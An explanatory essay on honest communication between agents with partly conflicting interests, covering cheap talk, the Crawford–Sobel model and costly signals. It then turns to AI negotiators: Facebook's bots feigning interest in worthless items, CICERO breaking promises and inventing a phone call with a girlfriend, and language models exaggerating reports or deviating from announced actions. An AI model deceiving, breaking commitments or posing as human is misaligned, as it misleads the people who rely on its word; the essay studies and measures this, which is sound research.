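# Credible and honest communication between agents whose interests partly conflict

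## The problem and the game theory behind it, 1973 to 2020

Two agents whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict can often both gain by sharing what they know, but each can also gain by misleading the other. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a mixed-motive setting. Examples include a buyer and a seller, or two governments negotiating over arms. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when one party in such a setting has good reason to believe the other. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the question more recently, as they began to build programs that negotiate and advise on behalf of people with different aims.

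In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) trace the problem in cooperative AI to each party's incentive to deceive and the other party's resulting risk of being deceived. Deception here means causing false beliefs in another party in pursuit of some other goal, whether by lies, omissions or misleading truths. A lie, more narrowly, is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own information or plan at the time.

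The damage occurs even if no one lies. A listener who knows that the speaker has a motive to mislead will discount true statements along with false ones, and both sides lose deals that would have helped them. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an investor and an entrepreneur who each hold private information about a possible business. Their combined information might show that the venture is worth starting, but if neither can trust the other's account, both may stay out. This loss does not arise when interests conflict completely, because each side does best to ignore any message the other wants to send.

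### Announcing a plan

The simplest kind of message is cheap talk, which does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Two small games from Dafoe and colleagues show that whether cheap talk works depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell in the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

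| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. The game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters are better off in the first, but hunting stag is risky. A hunter expects to do better with stag than with hare only if they think the chance of the other joining in is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Without talk, two cautious hunters may well settle for hare.

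If one of them says "stag", and the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker's best choice is to hunt stag too. The economist Joseph Farrell called this kind of announcement self-committing and argued that listeners should believe it. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, contrasts this with the stricter view of Robert Aumann, who held that the announcement must also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. In the table above, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does and so has no reason to lie. But if a hare hunter gets 0.5 when the other hunts stag, a speaker who intends to hunt hare also wants the listener to hunt stag, and so will also say "stag". Aumann conjectured that in such a game an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving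 Cheap Talk*). Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, were more hopeful that talk would help.

Chicken is harder. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to give way.

| Chicken | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **Swerve** | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

"I will drive straight" is self-committing because a listener who believes it swerves, and the speaker then does best to drive straight. It is not self-signalling, because a driver who secretly plans to swerve also prefers the other to swerve, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. Every driver therefore has reason to make the same announcement, and the listener learns nothing from it. Dafoe and colleagues observe that the listener may also feign deafness or confusion. If both drivers ignore all talk and play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each drives straight half the time. They crash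 in one meeting out of four and average 0.75 each, less than the 1 each they would get if both swerved.

In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly locks the steering wheel, unlike one who only promises not to swerve, is using a commitment device, which makes breaking one's word impossible or attaches a penalty to it. The other driver's best reply is to swerve. Plain talk can still help in some games where players disagree over who should give way. Farrell and Rabin cite laboratory experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which talk raised the rate of coordination in a milder game, the "battle of the sexes", where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

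### Reporting what one knows

Messages can also concern facts that only the speaker knows. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, that is about to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she tells Rayco the truth, because the wrong job would hurt her as well as Rayco. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and Rayco learns nothing. With even odds on her ability, Rayco's safer choice is then the undemanding job, so if her ability is high, she ends up bored and Rayco wastes her talent.

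Many cases fall between these two, and the standard treatment of them is that of Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, known to economists as the Crawford–Sobel model. One party, the sender, knows something and speaks. The other, the receiver, listens and acts. What the sender knows is a number *t*, the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in the version that is easiest to solve. After hearing a message the receiver picks an action *a*. Their losses are:

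- receiver: (*a* − *t*)²
- sender: (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to be higher by *b*, the sender's bias. Both parties know *b*. They agree that a higher state calls for a higher action and disagree only about how high the action should be.

Suppose first that the receiver takes every report at face value. With *b* = 0.12, a sender who sees a state of 0.50 does best to report 0.62. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention but hides this preference and tells the president that the conflict is very serious. If the receiver subtracts 0.12 from every report, the sender has reason to add 0.24. Farrell and Rabin point out that no fixed discount solves the problem, because the sender can always add the discount to the claim. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Economists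 call a set of rules incentive compatible if telling the truth is each party's best strategy, and this arrangement lacks that property.

The sender can still convey information if its messages are less precise. Between any two actions that the receiver might choose in an equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to *t* + *b*. Since *t* + *b* rises with *t*, there is a single cut-off state below which the sender prefers the lower action and above which it prefers the higher one. The states that lead to each action therefore form an unbroken interval, and the receiver learns from a message only which interval the state is in.

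The actions cannot be close together either. At the cut-off, the sender's ideal action is *b* above the cut-off and exactly halfway between the two neighbouring actions. A receiver who knows that the state is below the cut-off never chooses an action above it. The lower action is therefore at least *b* below the halfway point, so the two actions are at least 2*b* apart and only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, proves the general version of this argument. The original paper's theorem that such equilibria exist was right, but its proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

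The lengths of the intervals follow from the same condition. Call three successive boundaries *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂. On learning the interval, the receiver chooses its midpoint. A sender exactly at *t*₁ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, so its ideal action must be their average:

*t*₁ + *b* = ½ [ (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*

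Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, and the vagueness this creates at the top deters the sender from exaggerating. A sender near a boundary would like a slightly higher action, but the next one available is too high to be tempting.

If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if *b* is below 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)]. Up to seven intervals are possible at *b* = 0.01, while three require a bias below 1/12 and two a bias below 1/4. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, even though both parties still want higher actions in higher states.

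### A worked case

Let *b* = 0.12. Because this is between 1/12 and 1/4, an equilibrium can have at most two intervals. The second must be 0.48 longer than the first, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1]. The receiver chooses 0.13 on hearing "low" and 0.63 on hearing "high". A sender who sees 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so is indifferent. At 0.25 the sender's ideal action is 0.37, which is closer to 0.13, and at 0.27 it is 0.39, which is closer to 0.63. Senders therefore prefer "low" below 0.26 and "high" above it, and none gains by sending the wrong message.

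*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to test language models and gives the average losses for this case.

| How the sender talks, *b* = 0.12 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full honesty, and the receiver believes it | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Two intervals (the best equilibrium) | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

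The receiver's figures come from a standard formula. Within an interval of length *L*, the average squared error is *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*. The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus *b*² (0.0144), because a receiver who understands the sender's strategy is right on average. The sender cannot raise the average action, so whatever it does, it loses *b*² from its bias in addition to the loss from the receiver's imprecision.

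So the sender loses as much as the receiver does from its own lack of credibility. Before learning the state, it would sacrifice up to about 0.035 in payoff to bind itself to the truth. But a promise to be accurate is cheap talk. Once the sender has seen the state, the incentive to exaggerate returns, and it breaks the promise whether or not the promise was sincere when made. In the middle row of the table, the sender never lies, since "the state is above 0.26" is true whenever the sender conveys it. The loss comes entirely from the sender's inability to credibly say anything more precise.

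Neither side can bind itself in this model, and Wolitzky stresses that the result depends on this. If the receiver could commit to doing whatever the sender asked, the sender would ask for *t* + *b* and lose nothing. The receiver would lose *b*² = 0.0144, less than half of what it loses in the best equilibrium. But the receiver, like the sender, would have a reason to break its promise, because once the request revealed the state, it would rather subtract 0.12 from the request.

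### How far the result reaches

Babbling is an equilibrium for every value of *b*, even zero, because if the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well say anything. This leaves open which equilibrium to expect. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most intervals gives both parties a higher expected payoff than the others before the sender learns the state. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in cases such as Sally's first one, where the parties share a language and she has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

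The evidence on how people and programs actually play the game is mixed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang in which people conveyed less as their interests diverged, as the model predicts, but still conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play a version of the game many thousands of times. The programs mostly settled into an equilibrium, which at intermediate levels of bias was usually the most informative or second most informative one.

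The cut-off at 1/4 also assumes one sender with one number to report. When there is more to report, even a sender who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are may be able to say something credible. In an example Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which product it is, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both parties gain. With two informed senders, honest reports from both are an equilibrium if the receiver can answer any disagreement between them with an action that both dislike, though such an action does not always exist.

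### Costly signals

An action may convince people when words do not. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence studied employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and applicants who can get an education before they apply. Education serves as a costly signal, an action that convinces because it would cost too much for someone who lacks the quality signalled. For this to work, according to LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009), the signal must cost less for more productive people.

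Suppose that half of all workers produce 2 and the other half produce 1, and that employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A year of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker, who finds studying easier, 0.5. To isolate the signal, assume that education teaches nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* years of education and 1 to everyone else.

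Education raises the wage by 1. A less productive worker forgoes it if *y* is at least 1, since the cost would then be at least as large as the gain. A more productive worker gets it if 0.5*y* is at most 1, so *y* can be at most 2. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the types. The signal has to cost the less productive worker at least 1 and the more productive worker at most 1.

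All spending on the signal is wasted here, because total output stays the same. Each productive worker spends between 0.5 and 1. If nobody signalled, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the shortest education requirement that separates the two groups, a productive worker earns 2 and spends 0.5, which leaves the same 1.5, while a less productive worker falls from 1.5 to 1. Any longer requirement leaves productive workers worse off than if nobody signalled. They still cannot stop, because employers pay only 1 to a worker without the education.

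Signalling does better when the information improves a decision. In Sally's second case, Farrell and Rabin give an able Sally a payoff of 2 in the demanding job and 0 in the other, while a less able Sally gets 2 in the demanding job and 1 in the other. If taking a test lowers either one's payoff by slightly more than 1, only the able Sally gains by taking it. The test lets Rayco place her correctly, which raises her payoff by 2 and Rayco's by 1, so their combined gain is larger than the loss from taking the test.

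### Repeated dealings

Now suppose that the sender and receiver of the worked case meet repeatedly, with no fixed last round, and that the receiver learns the true state after each round. The receiver believes exact reports until it finds a false one, after which both play the two-interval equilibrium. One exaggeration reduces the sender's loss by at most 0.0144 in the current round but increases it by 0.0352 in every later round. Staying honest is therefore the sender's best choice if it values each round at least about 29 per cent as much as the one before. A modest concern for the future is enough to support full honesty, which is impossible in a single encounter, provided the receiver learns the truth in time to react.

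This kind of reasoning can fail when players know which round is last. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both will defect in the last round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to such finite games. A player can then gain from building a reputation, because the others are unsure what it wants.

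Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applied this kind of uncertainty to trust. The receiver does not know whether the sender shares its interests, and the sender can show that it is reliable only through its actions. A sender that repeatedly provides accurate and valuable information becomes credible, which helps to explain why long-term arrangements can hold without binding contracts. The theory also describes when a sender benefits from using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

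A hostile sender therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while. Suppose that a lie the receiver believes is worth 1 to the sender if told today and 3 if told tomorrow, and that lying today would end all trust. The hostile sender tells the truth today and lies tomorrow. If the receiver starts with even odds that the sender is friendly, an accurate report today should not change those odds, because friendly and hostile senders would both give it. If half of all hostile senders were impatient enough to lie today, the same report would raise the probability that the sender is friendly from 1/2 to 2/3.

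## Negotiating systems that misled people: Facebook's bots and CICERO, 2017 to 2022

The sender in these models chooses whichever message brings it the best result. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook trained a program to choose its words in much the same way, and had it bargain with people in plain English. Two parties negotiated over how to divide five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls. Each party had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. Some items were worth something to both parties, so they could not both score 10. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. Neither could check what the other said about its values, so the conversation was cheap talk.

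The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They trained a neural network to predict what a person with a given set of values would write next. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they added two methods meant to raise its score rather than imitate people. In reinforcement learning, the bot practised against a fixed copy of the imitation bot and became more likely to use wording that had led to high scores. The other method, rollouts, ran during the conversation. Before each turn, the bot drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

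The people in the dataset were mostly honest, so a bot that imitates them will seldom write a deceptive message. But Lewis and colleagues point out that such a message may earn a high reward. A bot that drafts ten messages and sends the one with the highest simulated score will send a deceptive message if it scores best, even though nobody programmed the bot to deceive.

The bots then negotiated with people. Failed negotiations count as zero in these averages.

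| Bot | Bot's score | Human's score | Deals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The bot with both methods beat its human partners but scored no more than the imitation bot had. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but more than two in five of its negotiations ended without one. Its partners scored much lower than the imitation bot's partners, so the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8. Repeating the same demand had worked well when the bot practiced against the imitation bot, but people often preferred to walk away with zero points.

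### A bid for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues write that their bots "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They found "numerous cases" in which a bot showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as a supposed compromise. They do not say how often this happened, but they print one example, a negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball.

| Value of each item | Book | Hat | Ball |
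|---|---|---|---|
| To the bot | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| To the human | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bot opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The human refused, writing that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The bot then said it needed the hats and offered the human the rest. They agreed, and the bot scored 10 and the human 6.

This was arguably deception because the books added nothing to the bot's score, so asking for them could help the bot only by giving it something to concede. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, which announced the work, explained that the parties had to infer each other's values from what they asked for. A request for the books therefore falsely suggested that the bot valued them.

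However, the opening message was an offer and made no claim about values. Bargainers commonly ask for more than they expect to get, and Facebook describes feigned interest as a tactic "that people use regularly". The bot may also have picked up "everything else" as a stock phrase from the human dialogues. Taking the books did not lower its score, since the hats alone were worth all 10 of its points. One dialogue is not enough to tell whether the books were bait. The only statement that contradicted what its speaker knew was the human's, because the ball was worth 2 points to them.

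The human also probably did not lose much. An honest opening request for both hats could have led to the same deal, and no other division would have given one party more without giving the other less. Giving the human one hat would have raised their score from 6 to 8 and cut the bot's from 10 to 5. But a human who knew that the bot scored points only for hats could have insisted on keeping one, since 5 points would still have been better for the bot than no deal. The human may therefore have lost 2 points because of the false impression.

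The bots also sometimes misled people by beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a different offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned from the human dialogues that such openings usually come just before a deal closes. A bot could learn this pattern from the data without understanding what agreement means. Alex Rudnicky, who studies communication between humans and robots, similarly said in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* that a bot can work through complex human behaviour "without having to truly understand what the complication is about".

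The plainest falsehood in the experiment came from the researchers, who told the human participants that their partners were human too.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented CICERO, a program that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had built to play Diplomacy, a board game known for its betrayals. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules. Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. In CICERO's games, if nobody did so, the players shared the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held.

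Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at the same time. Units can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's, and fleets can also carry armies across the sea. When two sides have equal support, neither usually moves, so players need one another's help to advance, but their agreements are not binding.

CICERO combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to estimate the other players' moves, then chooses CICERO's best move. It gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the moves CICERO plans for itself and the moves it will propose to the player it is writing to. The language model then writes a message that fits this intent. In an example from Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the program is playing France and plans for England to support a French move into Burgundy, so the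 message asks England for that support.

To learn this, the language model needed examples of messages paired with plans. Records of human games contain messages and final moves, but the two do not match when a player has lied. The researchers therefore trained a separate model, on a "truthful" subset of the games, to infer the plan that each message implied. To remove likely lies from this subset, they estimated how likely each turn was to draw a complaint on the next turn, such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5 per cent with the highest scores. The language model still learned from the liars' messages, but each was labelled with the plan it implied instead of the moves the liar went on to make.

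Expert players judged 93 per cent of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents. Filters then removed some of the remaining faulty messages. One group of classifiers screened for nonsense, and another check dropped messages that made CICERO's planned move look less likely. In a small test, the second check caught 65 per cent of the messages that did not match the plan.

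Another filter was meant to catch honest messages that would harm CICERO. If CICERO plans to attack a neighbour, for example, a frank message about its armies lets the neighbour prepare. The filter predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts and how that response would affect CICERO's expected score. If the drafts differed enough, it discarded the worst three. As in Facebook's rollouts, simulated consequences helped to decide what the program said, but CICERO used them only to reject messages. Such a filter can leave another player with a false belief by omission, although it does not add falsehoods.

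CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The website told users that the site took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that CICERO was in their game. Brown and colleagues say that they wanted to see whether the program could pass as human, and that players who knew might have favoured it or ganged up on it. They told all the players afterwards.

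### How an honest message becomes a broken promise

CICERO recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. Suppose it is playing France, plans to support England, and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England, which the planner rates more highly, so CICERO accepts and attacks. Each message was true to CICERO's plan when it was sent, but CICERO has broken its promise to England. Nothing in the design requires it to warn England of the change, and the filter that blocks messages harmful to its own position may block such a warning.

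Past conversation does have some influence on the final move. The planner picks the move with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that a human player who had held the same conversations would make that move. Suppose that a human would be 100 times as likely to keep the promise as to break it. The promised move then gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln(100), or about 0.014. With the whole game worth 1 and an average player's share about 0.143, CICERO breaks its promise whenever doing so raises its expected share of the score by more than 1.4 percentage points.

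Promises about later turns are even less grounded in CICERO's own planning. The planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players fills in the rest of the intent. CICERO's messages about next year are therefore based on a prediction of what a person in its position might plan.

CICERO's planner also doesn't account for the loss of future trust, a risk that can keep a sender honest in repeated dealings. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a game. DeepMind's Diplomacy agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, by contrast, could punish broken agreements. The league also hid usernames during games, so players could not easily carry a grudge against CICERO from one game to the next.

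### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, told Vice that CICERO played better when it did not lie (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*). He said it withheld information but usually answered direct questions honestly, even about whether it was going to attack. He thought this honesty helped CICERO because a player who admits to an attack is more believable when promising not to attack.

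In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the records of CICERO's games and concluded instead that it was deceptive. They hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept, and they found cases in which CICERO appeared to fail each test. They also count the Facebook bots as deceptive.

Park and colleagues' strongest example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO planned to betray England before it made the promise.

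The order of events is hard to reconcile with Meta's account, but it does not quite prove that CICERO lied. CICERO recalculates after every message, so it could have switched to defending England when it wrote to England and switched back when it wrote to Germany. Ruling this out would require knowing CICERO's intent when it made the promise. The promise could also have been an error, since the language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted CICERO's intent, and the filters missed some of them. Whichever explanation is right, England had a false belief about what France would do, and France gained from it.

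In other examples, CICERO more clearly broke a promise. It agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it first. These cases fit the changes of mind that Meta described. They are dishonest only if honesty includes keeping one's word, as Park and colleagues hold, or at least giving notice before breaking it.

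Park and colleagues also cite CICERO's reply to a player who asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage. It said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO's intents could not prevent this, because they cover only moves in the game. The language model had learned from human conversations in which people often discussed their personal lives. Brown and colleagues knew that it invented such details about itself, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. CICERO was therefore probably imitating those conversations rather than using the excuse strategically. The reply was still false, and it supported the player's mistaken belief that CICERO was a person.

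Meta's best argument is that no part of the system was designed to write false messages and several parts worked against them, in a game where people lie routinely. The best argument for Park and colleagues is that other players have to rely on what CICERO does, and a sincere promise is of little use to them if the next message can cancel it. But Park and colleagues selected their transcripts to show deception, so neither the transcripts nor Meta's description of the design can establish how often it happened.

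### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to try to measure the amount of deception in CICERO's play, which co-author Jonathan May called "an important and difficult question" in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). The researchers ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and CICERO in the remaining seats. Unlike Meta, they told the players in advance that they would face a bot. Before each round of talks, the humans entered the moves they planned. During the talks, they marked their own lies and the incoming messages they thought were lies.

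A program translated the messages into proposed moves and compared them with the orders that followed. It counted a broken promise when a player committed to a move but did something else, and successful persuasion when a player dropped a planned move for one another player had suggested.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken promises found | As a share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
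|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are both more deceptive and more persuasive than CICERO. The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 81 per cent of the cases that the detection program identified as successful persuasion were genuine, but only 51 per cent of those it identified as broken promises were. It also missed about 29 per cent of the broken promises. The program looked back only one message and could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, which specifies no particular move, so it would have missed some of the conduct that Park and colleagues describe.

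The shares in the table are of all messages, many of which promise nothing, so they do not show what proportion of its promises CICERO kept. CICERO also writes far more than people do, so the choice of denominator affects the comparison. Each CICERO broke about 1.3 promises per game, and each human broke about 1.4. These games therefore offer little support for the idea that CICERO was unusually treacherous, or that Meta had made it much more reliable than a human player.

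CICERO seemed to win mainly through tactics rather than communication, as Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded. It won 20 of the 24 games. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Communication may matter more in games against humans.

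Human players suspected that 14.4 per cent of CICERO's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other humans. These suspicions are weak evidence about CICERO's honesty, because people caught only five of the 45 lies that humans told one another. By the end of a game most players could tell which of the others were bots, so some of the suspicion may have been a reaction to playing with a machine. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used CICERO's own estimates of a position's value to flag offers that were too good to be true.

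Human players marked about 5.3 per cent of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

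## What language-model agents say and do, 2023 to 2026

Facebook and Meta built each of their negotiators for a single game. More recent experiments mostly test general-purpose language models, which learned to write from human text and get a description of the game only in the prompt. A program that learns only the game is a useful comparison.

The two programs in Condorelli and Furlan's experiment learned by trial and error, with no built-in language or theory. The sender kept a table of how well each of six arbitrary signals had worked in each of six states, and the receiver kept a similar table of actions for each signal. Both mostly repeated what had worked and experimented less and less, and their behavior typically stabilized within a million rounds. The sender conveyed less information as the bias grew, and the results matched the theory well when the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3.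 Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

The programs' behavior fit the theory less well when interests were closest. The states were 0.2 apart, so an honest sender with a bias below 0.1 had no reason to exaggerate, because claiming the next state up would overshoot its ideal by more than the truth fell short of it. Yet the programs became fully honest only when the bias was nearly zero. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message. Condorelli and Furlan have no firm explanation for this.

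### Language models as informed senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role. Each time, the model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The receiver was a statistical procedure that used the record of messages and states to estimate what each message implied about the state. Across 39,569 messages, the models revealed far more than the theory allows. The table shows the share of the uncertainty about the state that the messages removed. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format.

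| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% |

The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias, so a sender that saw 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 would write 0.62. When the bias was zero, they reported the state exactly.

This open exaggeration gains the sender nothing if the receiver knows the pattern, because the receiver subtracts the bias and chooses 0.50. The models did not exaggerate further to offset the correction, and doing so would not have helped them here, because the procedure fitted its correction to whatever they wrote. But a person who took 0.62 at face value would do exactly what the sender wanted. It is unclear whether these messages were lies, because most were bare numbers, and 0.62 is both a false report of the state and a true statement of the action the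 sender would like.

The researchers then told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four older models almost never did. These figures come from a direct check of the text, because the original scoring program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and so missed correct answers.

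A model may name the intervals without working them out, since the formula is probably in its training data. To check, the researchers gave the models a false hint about how many intervals there were, using a number that no equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named a true interval in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent.

None of the models adopted the equilibrium without the hint, and those that followed the hint usually did worse as a result. When the receiver corrects for any regular exaggeration, at a bias of 0.12 the sender loses more than three times as much by playing the two-interval equilibrium as by sending a precise message. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models preferred to be informative or would have become vague if vagueness had benefited them.

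People over-communicate too. Cai and Wang found this in a 2006 experiment, and Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, list three other laboratory studies with the same result. They also cite studies in which receivers trusted biased messages too much, and others in which receivers discounted them too heavily. Condorelli and Furlan cite Cai and Wang as finding slight under-communication, but that paper's title begins with "Overcommunication". The language models thus depart from the theory in the same direction as people, though perhaps for different reasons. A person may dislike lying or may not have worked out the incentives. The reasoning models mostly worked them out, answering correctly in 41 of 45 cases when asked outside the game which action each side would prefer.

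### Breaking promises that someone else made

A speaker who announces an action, unlike one who reports a fact, can still decide whether the statement comes true. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. On average, the models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

The researchers assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same choices. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it had publicly announced an action, told it what the others had announced, and asked what it would actually do. They also instructed it to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". A model may therefore have been assigned an announcement that it would never have made. Deviating from the announcement cannot be a lie, because the model had no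 plan for the announcement to contradict. It is a broken promise only if an agent is bound by a promise that someone else wrote for it.

The design also affects how to read the 56.6 per cent, because the scenarios cover every combination of announcements. A program that ignored its own announcement would therefore deviate half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options, which averages two-thirds if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini deviated at that same rate, 66.7 per cent, at every group size. Most of the other models deviated less often, and Qwen3-30B in only 29.4 per cent of scenarios, which suggests that even an assigned announcement had some influence.

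Many of the deviations were harmless. In the El Farol Bar game, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the players go. If a model in a group of five has announced that it will stay at home, and only one other player has announced a visit, the model can go after all and gain without hurting anyone. When a harmless, profitable deviation was available, the models took it 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.4 per cent when a deviation would benefit the model at the group's expense. Deviations were classified on the assumption that the other players would do as they announced.

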